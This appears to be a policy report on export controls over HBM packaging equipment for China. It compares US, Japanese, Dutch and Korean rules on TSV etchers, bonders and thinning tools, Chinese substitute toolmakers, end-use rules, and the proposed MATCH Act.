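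Most of the new requirements did not apply to shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and 24 other EU members. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

BIS said the exempt governments belonged to international export control groups and had the legal authority to control the most important tools. This does not fully explain the exemption, because South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but was not exempt. US officials gave CSIS a more practical reason, describing the exemption as an incentive for South Korea because BIS could offer to leave licensing to Seoul once it adopted similar controls.

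#### TSV etchers

The destination-based rule covers the tools in BIS's strictest entries, including both kinds of TSV etcher. The exemption depends mainly on where the exporter is. A Japanese company can ship a TSV etcher from Japan without a US licence under this rule, but its subsidiary in Singapore needs one to ship the same machine from there. Chinese-owned exporters do not qualify for the exemption, wherever they ship from.

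A country outside the 33 can get the same treatment by adopting "equivalent" controls. BIS requires the country to have the tool on its control list and to review licence applications under the same policy as the United States. South Korea could add both kinds of TSV etcher to its list and still not qualify if it judged applications more leniently. Japan does not have to meet these requirements because BIS exempted it by name.

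#### Bonders and thinning tools

The buyer-based rule covers many more packaging tools. It applies to sales involving companies with a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List, and it covers most of 3B991, an entry controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons that includes some die bonders and wafer-thinning machines.

This rule restricts shipments from South Korea less than those from Singapore or Malaysia. Because South Korea is in Country Group A:5, its shipments to a Footnote 5 buyer generally need a US licence only for tools in 3B993, and only if Korea lacks equivalent controls. That entry includes no bonders or grinders, so a Korean company could ship such a buyer a thermocompression bonder from Incheon without a licence under this rule.

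Singapore and Malaysia are outside A:5, so the toolmaker's headquarters also matters. A company based in Singapore needs a US licence to send a 3B991 bonder from there to a Footnote 5 buyer, as does a Korean company shipping from Malaysia. Besi, which has a large factory in Malaysia, probably does not, because its parent company is in the Netherlands. But the text refers to where an exporter "is headquartered *or*" where its ultimate parent is, so read literally, the stricter requirement could also apply to a Dutch-owned subsidiary with its own head office in Malaysia.

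The table shows how these rules treat tools from four places, assuming that the tools are foreign-made, that US law applies only through the December 2024 rules, and that the bonder matches the description in 3B991.

| Shipped from | Toolmaker's headquarters | TSV etcher for any plant in China | Bonder for a Footnote 5 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan | No US licence | No US licence |
| South Korea | South Korea | US licence, unless Korea has equivalent controls | No US licence |
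| Singapore | Singapore | US licence, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | US licence |
| Malaysia | Netherlands | US licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Probably no US licence |

A Singaporean bonder maker's one possible way around a refusal is to point to a comparable bonder from Japan or the Netherlands. BIS reviews applications case by case if a foreign-made tool does the same job and does not need a licence under the rule, unless the buyer's Entity List entry provides otherwise. BIS would then have to consider whether a refusal would do more than send the order to a competitor.

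American toolmakers also have factories in the region, including Lam Research's in Malaysia and Applied Materials' in Singapore. Leaving these countries off the exempt list makes it harder for an American company to avoid the controls by building tools there. It also means that two identical bonders from neighbouring factories can be treated differently under the law because their makers have different parent companies.

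### The four countries compared

The table covers licences required because of what an item is, not because of who buys it or how it is used. "Not established" means the country's position in late 2026 is uncertain. For Japan, "none added" refers to its amendments from July 2023 to February 2026.

| Item | United States | Japan | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etchers | Licence for China | Licence for all destinations | Not established | Not established |
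| Reveal etchers | Licence for China | Licence for all destinations | Not established | Not established |
| Bonders | No licence; some are AT-only items | None added | No control announced | Not on the Wassenaar list; Korean additions not established |
| Thinning tools | No licence for grinders; some are AT-only items | None added | No control announced | Not on the Wassenaar list; Korean additions not established |
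| HBM stacks | Licence for China, with an exception for some older stacks | None added | No control announced | Not on the Wassenaar list; Korean additions not established |

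## Packaging tools that still ship to China without a licence

A Chinese company needs about a dozen kinds of machine to turn DRAM wafers into HBM stacks and mount the stacks beside a processor. The United States requires a licence to export two of them to China, the etchers that make through-silicon vias (TSVs) and those that reveal the vias after grinding. The others are either controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons or not on any control list, so they can go to China without a licence unless the buyer or the use triggers a requirement.

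Whether a tool is AT-only or unlisted makes little difference to most sales, but it can matter for tools made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on foreign-made tools for Footnote 5 buyers covers only equipment that matches a listed description. A Singaporean company that ships a wafer prober from Singapore to such a buyer may need a US licence, because probers are in AT-only entry 3B992. The rule does not apply if the same company ships a moulding press, because moulding presses match no listed description.

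### The tools and their makers

Exporters normally classify their own products, and some of the descriptions are decades old. The table therefore gives the likely status of a typical production model. It includes TSV etchers for comparison.

| Tool | Likely US status | Main makers | How specific to HBM or AI chips | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etcher | Licensed | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US) | Medium | AMEC, Naura |
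| Thermocompression bonder | AT-only or unlisted | Hanmi, Hanwha Semitech (South Korea); ASMPT (Singapore) | High for HBM models | PrecisioNext, unproven in volume in 2025 |
| Hybrid bonder | AT-only or unlisted | Besi (Netherlands), EV Group (Austria) | Medium | Naura, with orders |
| Temporary bonder and debonder | Probably unlisted; debonders unclear | EV Group (Austria), SUSS (Germany), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Low | Kingsemi |
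| Grinder | AT-only or unlisted | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Low | Hwatsing, first shipments |
| Polisher | Probably unlisted | Applied Materials (US), Ebara (Japan) | Low | Hwatsing, in HBM lines |
| Blade or laser saw | Probably unlisted | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Low | GL Tech |
| Plasma dicer | Usually AT-only | KLA (US), Panasonic (Japan) | Medium | AMEC, in customer tests |
| Copper plater for TSVs | Probably unlisted | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US) | Medium | Naura, ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary |
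| Packaging stepper | AT-only | Canon (Japan), ASML (Netherlands) | Low | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment |
| Moulding and underfill tools | Probably unlisted | Towa (Japan), Besi (Netherlands), Nordson (US) | Low | Sold for simpler packages; use in HBM not established |
| Memory tester | Probably unlisted | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Medium | Seichitech |
| Wafer prober | AT-only | Tokyo Electron, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Low | Sidea |

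### Bonders

Thermocompression bonders are the tools in the table most closely tied to HBM, and Hanmi Semiconductor sells most of them. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) cites a TechInsights survey that puts Hanmi's share of the HBM bonder market at 71.2%. The 90% share that news reports often gave in 2025 was for HBM3E alone.

The number of machines is fairly small, so a government could probably track each one. Herald Business (2026) reports that SK hynix ordered 44.2 billion won of Hanmi bonders for HBM4, which the newspaper estimates is about 15 machines at roughly 3 billion won (about $2 million) each. Micron ordered around 50 in spring 2025.

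SK hynix buys these bonders even though it melts its solder joints in an oven. It probably uses them to place the dies and hold them in position beforehand. A Chinese company would therefore need a similar machine for either solder method.

Hanmi's competitors could also supply Chinese buyers. Thermocompression bonders returned Hanwha Semitech to profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026). DIGITIMES reported in December 2025 that SK hynix had ordered bonders for HBM4 from ASMPT. Under the US rule on foreign-made tools, ASMPT may need a licence to ship a bonder from Singapore to a Footnote 5 buyer, while the Korean makers can ship from South Korea without a licence.

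Hybrid bonders matter more for future HBM. The head of research at Semes, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, expects manufacturers to start using them in earnest with HBM5 (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열*).

Hanmi's chairman was more sceptical in July 2025. *Hanmi Semiconductor says hybrid bonders too costly for HBM4, HBM5 production*, by Jiang and Wu, reports that he called hybrid bonders impractical and too expensive for the next generations of HBM. He had an interest in saying so because Hanmi dominates the older technology. The company is now building a hybrid bonder factory, which it plans to open in the first half of 2027.

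The American company Applied Materials agreed in October 2026 to raise its stake in Besi, the leading hybrid bonder maker, from 9% to about 20%, subject to US antitrust review. Their joint system, Kinex, cleans the dies, aligns and bonds them to a wafer, and inspects the result. Combining these steps reduces contamination and misalignment. It may also affect the classification. 3B991 covers systems that incorporate equipment it describes, so a bonder that is unlisted by itself could become part of an AT-only system.

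Makers of camera sensors and flash memory also use hybrid bonding, mostly to join whole wafers. Machines that place single dies on a wafer are closer to what an HBM maker needs. AI Frontiers points out that the 2024 controls do not target either kind of bonding machine, and recommends considering restrictions on hybrid bonding systems, plasma dicers and tools that measure how well layers line up.

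### Thinning, polishing and dicing

Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu sell grinders and saws to factories making almost every type of chip, so these tools are poor indicators of HBM production. The thinning item in 3B991 is ambiguous because it covers processing the back of thin wafers "and the subsequent separation thereof". If "separation" means cutting the wafer into dies, the item would cover a machine that both grinds and cuts. If it means taking the wafer off its carrier, the item could cover some debonders instead, but neither reading covers temporary bonders.

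Chemical mechanical polishers are probably unlisted, because a note to the same item on eCFR excludes single-side polishing machines.

Plasma dicers are themselves silicon etchers. They use plasma to remove narrow lanes between the dies, often by the same Bosch process that makes TSVs. The licensed item covers equipment "designed for" etching TSVs, so a maker that designed its machine for dicing would normally classify it under the broader item for dry etchers in 3B991. Whether a Chinese buyer could adapt a plasma dicer to etch TSVs would depend on the model. The machine would have to hold whole wafers instead of wafers mounted on dicing tape, and etch narrow holes of even depth.

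Some plasma dicers could still need a licence under another part of 3B001, which sets the same three conditions as Japan's 2023 entry for dry etchers. A note includes machines that cycle gases through a plasma. But the item requires twenty temperature zones, which few dicers are likely to need.

### Plating, lithography, moulding and testing

The machines that line a via with insulator and a thin metal layer are often AT-only items, because 3B991 covers many chemical vapour deposition and sputtering tools. That entry has no item for electroplating, and the plating item in 3B001 applies only to cobalt. A buyer that can't import an advanced TSV etcher can therefore still import the machine that fills the vias with copper.

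Packaging steppers are controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons because they fall under 3B991, which covers wafer lithography tools with a light source below 400 nanometres, whatever their resolution. Canon's packaging steppers use 365-nanometre light. 3B991 excludes contact and proximity aligners, which hold the mask against the wafer or just above it, even if they use the same light.

No description in 3B991 fits the moulding presses and underfill dispensers that HBM makers use. The closest one covers machines that seal heated caps onto ceramic packages, which is a different process.

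Under the test equipment entry, a wafer prober is AT-only if it can test devices with more than 68 terminals, which a prober for HBM dies should easily do. The item for integrated circuit testers excludes memory testers, although a memory tester is better evidence than a prober of what a factory makes.

### Why the two etchers do not stop a packaging line

A packaging plant that receives wafers with vias already made and filled needs only the reveal etcher. Requiring licences for the two machines would not stop a production line, because buyers have several other ways to do either step.

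To replace an imported TSV etcher, a Chinese memory maker could buy one from AMEC or Naura. It would have to adjust its process and run trials, since the shape of the hole affects how well the insulator coats it and the copper fills it. It could instead import an etcher that falls just short of one of the three thresholds, such as the etch rate of 7 micrometres per minute.

Halving a machine's etch rate cuts its output by less than half, because the handling time stays the same. Suppose each hole is 50 micrometres deep and loading and unloading take three minutes per wafer. One chamber processes about 5.9 wafers an hour at 7 micrometres per minute, and about 3.5 at half that rate. The factory would need 1.7 times as many of the slower chambers to match the output of the faster ones.

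For the reveal step, the buyer would need a way to remove the last few micrometres of silicon evenly. It has at least three options besides a Chinese reveal etcher:

- an imported dry etcher without the specialised endpoint detection, with the operator measuring each wafer first and setting the time accordingly;
- wet etching, since the licensed item covers only dry etchers and 3B001's wet etching item requires high selectivity for silicon-germanium;
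- more polishing, at the risk of smearing copper across the surface.

All three would probably lower yield, especially on wafers that come out of the grinder uneven. The controls therefore raise costs, but the buyer can still import the tools to plate, thin, bond, mould and test, and has to work around only two steps.

CXMT has evidently found a way to do both, since it was sending HBM3E samples to Chinese chip designers by October 2026. It is unclear whether it used Chinese or imported etchers.

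A shortage of thermocompression bonders would be harder to work around, at least in the near term. Fewer companies make them, and the best-known Chinese alternative was still unproven in 2025.

### Hanmi's reported halt in sales to China

In May 2025 EE Times China, a trade publication, reported that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping them thermocompression bonders. *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (13 May 2025), from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, relayed the report in English as a rumour and discussed the effects "if confirmed".

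Neither Hanmi nor the South Korean government appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the report. BIS had not listed the bonders, although there were rumours that Washington might tighten controls on Chinese HBM production. EE Times China left open whether the United States had pressured Hanmi.

The reported decision would have been a sudden change. Less than three weeks earlier, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cited a report by the Korean outlet Money Today that bonder orders were rising as China expanded HBM2 production.

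Hanmi could probably have afforded to give up those orders. Asia Business Daily's *Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders* reported in July 2025 that Micron's demand for Hanmi's equipment had overtaken SK hynix's. Taiwan accounted for half of Hanmi's sales in the first half of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hanmi*. With American customers and plenty of other orders, Hanmi would have had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute with Washington, even without a formal request.

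EE Times China predicted that a halt would sharply slow China's expansion of HBM capacity, hurt yields and raise wafer costs by nearly 30%. Reuters' sources gave a yield of 20% to 30% for CXMT's HBM3E in October 2026. A shortage of good bonders could explain that yield, but poor DRAM dies could explain it equally well, so it is weak evidence that the halt took place.

Hanmi was still promoting its machines in China in March 2026. It was an official sponsor of SEMICON China, a trade fair in Shanghai, where it unveiled two new "2.5D" bonders and a wider model for future HBM. The 2.5D machines mount processors and HBM on an interposer, the last step in making an AI chip. The halt may have ended by then or covered only some products or customers, or the original report of it may have been wrong. Hanmi's presence at the fair does not show that a Chinese company bought any of the machines.

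Hanmi has since put more emphasis on the United States. It announced in May 2026 that it would open a subsidiary there by the end of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Establish U.S. Subsidiary*. Hsiao's *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (2026) reports Hanmi's warning that demand for bonders could exceed supply from 2027. Chinese buyers may then have trouble getting bonders even if the sales are still legal.

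If the halt happened, it had no published definition, start date or procedure for exceptions. Outsiders cannot tell which models it covered, and Hanmi could have reversed it without announcing it. It also would not have bound Hanwha Semitech or ASMPT.

### Chinese substitutes in 2026

China's largest toolmakers have been moving from wafer fabrication equipment into packaging. Analysts cited in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) say that export controls block the tools for making the smallest transistors, so connecting chips more densely is one of the few ways left to narrow the performance gap.

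The most detailed account is 박 (2026), *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, a September article in the Korean newspaper ETNews. Much of the information about Chinese tools comes from their makers, and "launched" can mean anything from a working prototype to a product in several factories. The table lists the tools closest to volume use first.

| Tool | Company | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced polishers | Hwatsing | In HBM production lines |
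| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Naura | Past customer tests, with orders |
| Hybrid bonder | Nuohe Jianwei | Repeat orders, but no mass production |
| Thinning machine for advanced memory | Hwatsing | First shipment in early 2026 |
| Plasma dicer | AMEC | In tests at major Chinese customers |
| Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Naura | Launched |
| Copper plater for TSVs | Naura | Launched in 2026 |
| Deposition tool for the metal under solder bumps | AMEC | In development |

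Hwatsing's polishers are the only tools here reported in the article to be in use for HBM production, and it gives no figures for their number or their share of the work. The company's new thinning machine is at a much earlier commercial stage. A first shipment is often followed by a long period of testing at the customer's plant, so it is too early to treat the machine as a replacement for Disco's grinders.

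Two accounts based on Naura's half-year report differ on how far its die-to-wafer bonder has progressed. 박 writes that the bonder has entered the "customer application" stage. Yicai Global's *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026) says it has passed customer verification and won "mass orders", which may only mean that customers ordered several machines at once. Neither account says that anyone is using the bonder to make HBM.

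In October 2026, Naura also agreed to pay 405 million yuan for Nuohe Jianwei, a Beijing startup that makes hybrid bonders. Naura says the startup's machines can align surfaces with nanometre-level precision, but the startup is losing money and has not reached mass production.

These hybrid bonders would not directly replace Hanmi's thermocompression machines, since most current HBM is stacked with solder. In May 2025, EE Times China named PrecisioNext's Loong series as the only Chinese contender in thermocompression, but described it as unproven in mass production and limited to a few processes, such as the one using a non-conductive film. CXMT may have tested the Loong machines in the year and a half since.

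AMEC, which has the broadest stated ambition, aims to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment needed for advanced packaging within five years, through its own research and acquisitions. The target refers to its product range, not its market share.

*中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites estimates by a Chinese research firm that, across the whole chip industry, domestic products account for about 23% of China's spending on new chip-making equipment and 35% of installed machines. The gap probably means Chinese machines are cheaper on average. The estimates do not separate packaging from wafer fabrication, so they cannot show how close China is to replacing imported bonders or grinders.

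## End-use and end-user rules in place of listed tools

Most buyers in China may be able to import a given bonder without a licence, but a licence may be required if it is going to a particular company or factory. The United States relies on such restrictions for most packaging equipment because it controls few of the tools themselves. The main restrictions on buyers come from the Entity List, and those on factories come from section 744.23 of BIS's export regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*.

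### What an exporter has to find out

Suppose an American company gets an order from China for a thermocompression bonder that fits the AT-only entry 3B991. It has to answer four questions:

1. Who is the buyer? If a company on the Entity List is a party to the sale, the exporter will normally need a licence, even for an unlisted machine.
2. What does the site make? The exporter needs a licence if the bonder will help develop or produce chips at a site that makes advanced-node ones, including DRAM that meets any of BIS's tests.
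3. What does the exporter know about the site? BIS counts having reason to know as knowledge, so an exporter cannot safely ignore obvious signs.
4. Has BIS sent a letter? BIS can inform an exporter that sales to a certain buyer need a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use.

A foreign toolmaker also has to work out whether its machine is subject to US export controls. If it is not, section 744.23 does not apply to the sale.

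Section 744.23 can require a licence because an exporter does not know whether a Chinese plant makes advanced-node chips. This applies when the exporter knows that its machine will help produce chips at the plant and the machine has an entry in the electronics part of the control list. The requirement therefore covers an AT-only bonder but not a moulding press that matches no entry. This gives the bonder's seller a reason to find out what the plant makes, but may discourage the press's seller from asking.

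Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can issue an individual notice. If the notice is oral, BIS has to follow it with a written one within two working days. The notice applies only to the company that receives it, so a competitor without one may be free to make the same sale. But a company without a notice still has to answer the other questions.

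When a licence is required, officials consider the technology level, the customers, the exporter's compliance plans and existing contracts. They presume denial for most Chinese-owned plants. Under the current text, they instead review an application case by case, with no presumption of approval, if a foreign-made machine does the same job and needs no licence under the section. Korean and Dutch companies sell comparable bonders, so an American bonder maker could often ask for this treatment.

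### Whether stacking HBM is a back-end step

Section 744.23's limits on chip factories do not count "back-end steps such as assembly, test, or packaging" as production, provided that the steps "do not alter the integrated circuit technology level". The section does not define "technology level".

Attaching finished HBM stacks and a processor to an interposer probably falls within the exclusion, because it doesn't change the processor's transistors or the density of each memory stack. An American company can therefore probably sell a Chinese packaging company a bonder for this work without a licence under section 744.23, even if the finished product is an AI chip.

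Stacking the memory dies is harder to classify, because BIS measures density across the whole stack. If the early HBM2 stack described above, with 32 gigabits on 92 square millimetres, has four memory dies, then one die has a density of about 0.09 gigabits per square millimetre, two have 0.17, and three have 0.26, which is over the limit of 0.20. If the dies did not already meet one of BIS's other tests, stacking has turned ordinary DRAM into an advanced-node chip, and the exclusion should not apply.

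Many newer HBM dies probably count as advanced before anyone stacks them, because of their small memory cells or large number of vias. An exporter could argue that stacking these dies does not alter their technology level. BIS could reply that stacking eight dies multiplies the density by eight, and density is one of its own measures of an advanced chip. The exporter's reading would also, oddly, exempt the stacking of advanced dies but not of older ones.

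The stricter reading better fits the stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote that it changed the DRAM definition in December 2024 to prevent workarounds, "especially the production of high bandwidth memory for advanced computing ICs". *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, also interprets the change as closing potential loopholes. HBM stacking is therefore probably controlled, but the text leaves room for doubt. BIS invites exporters to ask for an advisory opinion if they are unsure whether a step qualifies for the exclusion.

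The exclusion mentions only production, not development. A bonder used to develop a new stacking process might therefore need a licence even if an identical machine used for volume production did not.

The table applies section 744.23 to American-made tools, assuming that the buyer is not on the Entity List and BIS has sent no letter.

| What the buyer will do | AT-only bonder | Unlisted moulding press |
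|---|---|---|
| Join HBM and a processor at a packaging company | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| Stack HBM at a plant known to make advanced DRAM | Probably needs a licence | Probably needs a licence |
| Stack memory at a plant that may or may not make advanced DRAM | May need a licence | No licence, unless the exporter has reason to know more |
| Package ordinary chips at a plant known to make only older ones | No licence | No licence |

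### Parts for Chinese bonder makers

Another part of section 744.23 restricts supplies to Chinese companies that make chip-making equipment. In December 2024, BIS removed the distinction between front-end and back-end equipment from this part. It said the change would simplify compliance and reduce the risk that companies would buy parts supposedly for back-end machines and use them in front-end ones.

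An exporter now needs a licence to send a Chinese toolmaker any item on the control list if the item is for developing or producing equipment described in 3B991 or several other entries. This applies even if the item is controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons. The requirement also covers a listed part that is first built into a foreign-made component.

Suppose PrecisioNext, the Chinese maker of thermocompression bonders, orders a listed American chip to build into its Loong machines. If the Loong fits the description in 3B991, the supplier needs a licence. But a Chinese packaging company may be able to import a finished bonder without one. The rules could therefore slow the development of Chinese bonders and give Chinese companies a reason to keep importing foreign ones.

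The requirement does not cover unlisted parts, which probably include many ordinary motors, frames and cables. BIS has asked industry to identify entries for equipment with no front-end use, and it could remove those entries from this control.

### Sales to Footnote 5 companies

The back-end exclusion does not help a company selling to a Footnote 5 buyer, because it applies only to section 744.23. BIS exempts these sales from that section's limits on chip factories because the Entity List already requires licences for them. The seller may therefore need a licence even for a bonder that will do ordinary packaging.

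The Footnote 5 rule covers foreign-made tools in all of 3B991 except two items. BIS says exclusions of this kind are for masks, the patterned plates used in lithography. Bonders that fit 3B991 therefore fall within the rule's product scope, but whether a sale needs a licence also depends on where the tool ships from and who makes it.

The rule applies if the exporter knows that a Footnote 5 company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the final recipient or the user. It also applies if the tool will become part of equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. It probably does not apply to a bonder sold to an independent packaging company that merely has a Footnote 5 chipmaker as a customer, so the chipmaker could send its dies to that company for packaging.

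BIS named the Footnote 5 companies in a separate Entity List rule published with the December 2024 controls and said it would add others as it found them. CXMT is not on the Entity List, so it cannot have a Footnote 5 designation.

The December rules also created License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility, which lets suppliers send some equipment to a listed company that is not making advanced-node chips. Only one company was eligible at first. Exporters who use the exception have to report to BIS several times:

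1. They give 45 days' notice of each shipment, with the buyer's name and address, a description of the item, its price and the expected shipping date.
2. Within 30 days of installing chip-making equipment, they report what they installed, for whom and when.
3. Every February they confirm that the equipment is not making advanced-node chips. This continues while they service it and for at least five years after the last service.
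4. If they learn that the plant has switched to advanced-node production, they tell BIS within one business day.

BIS expected 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year. The exception excludes equipment in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994, but an exporter could use it for an unlisted moulding press or a bonder controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons. BIS would then have a record of where the machine was and how it was being used, without having to write a technical definition of it.

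### Checks by chip factories and packaging companies

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know how a customer will use them. Under its January 2025 due-diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a. Foundries and packaging companies can set this presumption aside if BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer, or overcome it in other ways.

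Under the rule as issued, one way was for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the rule set higher ceilings of 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS thus treated HBM as a sign that a chip was more likely to be for AI.

A packaging company is well placed to make these checks because it handles all the parts. A foundry that makes one die may not know how many other dies will share the package, or whether it will include HBM.

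However, counting a chip's transistors and checking it for HBM does not reveal who owns the company that designed it. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule sharply cut back the fast track for chips handled by approved packaging companies. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The article says the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies, which had used the fast track to quickly handle orders from designers in those countries.

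There has also been some doubt about enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce a Biden-era control on how chipmakers check their customers, probably the one discussed here.

### Subsidiaries and new company names

A company on the Entity List can try to buy equipment through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's affiliates rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50% owned by them. For example, if a Footnote 5 chipmaker owned 60% of a packaging company, the packaging company would face the same restrictions as the chipmaker. Those restrictions would no longer apply automatically if the chipmaker reduced its stake to 45% and no other listed company held a share.

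The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Federal Register (2025) notice suspended it for a year. BIS has since extended the suspension to January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce in its headline. The extension adds only two months, so exporters have little time to prepare if BIS lets the rule return.

Even when in force, the affiliates rule would not catch a new company with no ownership link to a listed one. BIS's December 2024 guidance partly addresses this gap with red flags. One is a new customer whose senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a listed company. Another is a request for a machine that the supplier originally designed or modified for a customer that is now listed. A bonder maker might recognise the second red flag if the order's specifications match an earlier HBM production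 line. An order for a standard grinder would be harder to spot.

### Catch-all controls in Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea

Japan, the European Union and South Korea also have catch-all controls on unlisted goods. An exporter generally needs a licence if it knows, or the government tells it, that the goods may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain conventional military uses. The Netherlands applies the EU version. The exact tests and the destinations they cover differ between jurisdictions.

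These controls mainly concern weapons, whereas section 744.23 concerns the generation of chip a plant makes. If Disco sold a grinder to a CXMT plant that makes HBM for commercial data centres, it could not conclude from the plant's production of advanced DRAM alone that the grinder was for a weapon. The Pentagon's listing of CXMT as a Chinese military company might lead Disco to enquire further, but the listing is not decisive under Japanese law.

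If an allied government saw a military risk in a particular sale, it could still use its power to notify the exporter and stop a shipment of bonders without adding bonders to its list. But it would have to learn of the sale first, and it might never do so if the exporter didn't apply for a licence.

### Unlisted tools, resale and mixed sites

End-use rules can cover tools that no one has defined well. Section 744.23 can apply to a moulding press, a memory tester or a grinder without BIS having to set a technical threshold that separates HBM machines from ordinary ones. If memory makers switched from solder to hybrid bonding, BIS could restrict the new machines without first adding an entry to the control list.

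The drawback of this flexibility is that each exporter has to investigate its customers, and two exporters can reach different conclusions about the same plant. Officials do not receive a record of every sale, because an exporter that decides it needs no licence under section 744.23 does not have to apply for one.

Resale makes the investigation harder. US law treats a change of user or use within China as a transfer, which can need its own licence, but the original supplier may not hear of the change and a Chinese reseller may not apply for one. BIS's red flags include a distributor with no factory ordering a machine that the supplier normally customises or installs, and a request to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work.

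Suppliers have some chance of finding out where a complex bonder has gone, because its owner may want engineers and spare parts from the manufacturer. They would have less chance with a simple machine that a local company can maintain.

Mixed sites cause a similar problem. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but a bridge or tunnel to a building that makes advanced-node chips is a red flag. Unless BIS issues an advisory opinion clearing the older plant, the exporter has to treat the two buildings as one. Unconnected buildings do not raise this red flag. A memory maker could order bonders for an older plant and later move them across the road to an HBM line. The move would change the machines' use and could require a licence, but BIS and the supplier might not know about it.

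## Objections to listing bonders and wafer-thinning tools

If governments listed bonders and grinders, exporters would need a licence for every sale to China, and officials would no longer depend on exporters to work out what each plant makes. BIS has published no rule that would list these tools, so the objections come mostly from arguments about chip-making equipment in general. In 2026 most of those arguments have been about the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press allies to adopt American controls.

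### What the MATCH Act would control

Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, singles out the Netherlands and Japan as the allies whose rules the bill is meant to change.

The April text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), defines the equipment by a test and a minimum list. Under the test, a tool is covered if US agencies find that no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. The minimum list has three parts:

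- all equipment that already needs a licence for any destination in those countries;
- all deep ultraviolet immersion scanners, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools and "through silicon via deposition and etch tools", whatever their performance;
- everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless the agencies decide otherwise.

The April bill therefore lists packaging tools, but not bonders, grinders or saws. It would remove the three thresholds that now exclude slower or less precise TSV etchers. It would also add the machines that line and fill the vias. A copper plater deposits metal from a liquid, so it would probably count as a deposition tool, but the bill does not define the term.

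In June, Baumgartner offered a revised version for the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) names no packaging tool. Its minimum list consists of 3B001, 3B002 and a group of deep ultraviolet scanners from 3B993. The list still covers both kinds of TSV etcher, because they are in 3B001, but it does not cover the deposition tools.

Under either version, the agencies could add a bonder if it passed the test. A thermocompression bonder for HBM might well pass, since the best-known Chinese model was unproven in volume production in 2025. A polisher would be less likely to pass, because HBM production lines already use Hwatsing's. The June text compares Chinese tools with those sold by the United States and its allies, not with the market leader's, so a Chinese machine that matched a second-rank Japanese one might be enough to keep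 a tool off the list.

Both versions could also stop sales of bonders without listing them. They would restrict supplying certain Chinese plants with any item that is or can be made subject to US export rules. This includes foreign machines that contain a chip presumed to depend on US technology, so a Hanmi bonder with ordinary control electronics would probably be covered. The April bill applies this restriction to all CXMT plants. The June version applies it to Chinese-owned plants that make advanced-node chips, which should include CXMT's HBM lines. Both exempt existing plants that foreign companies own and run, such as SK hynix's in Wuxi.

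| | April 2026 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging tools named | TSV deposition and etch tools | None |
| First review of equipment due | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales to restricted plants | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing tools at those plants | Denial | Licence required |
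| Expiry | 5 years | 5 years |

If an ally missed the deadline, the US government would have to apply its own controls to that country's equipment. Japan's record suggests that the length of the deadline matters. Its entries for TSV etchers took effect 177 days after the American ones, so Japan would have missed the 150-day April deadline but met the 240-day June one. In November, Stanciuc (2026) still gave the deadline as 150 days in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, so there is some doubt about which version negotiators were using.

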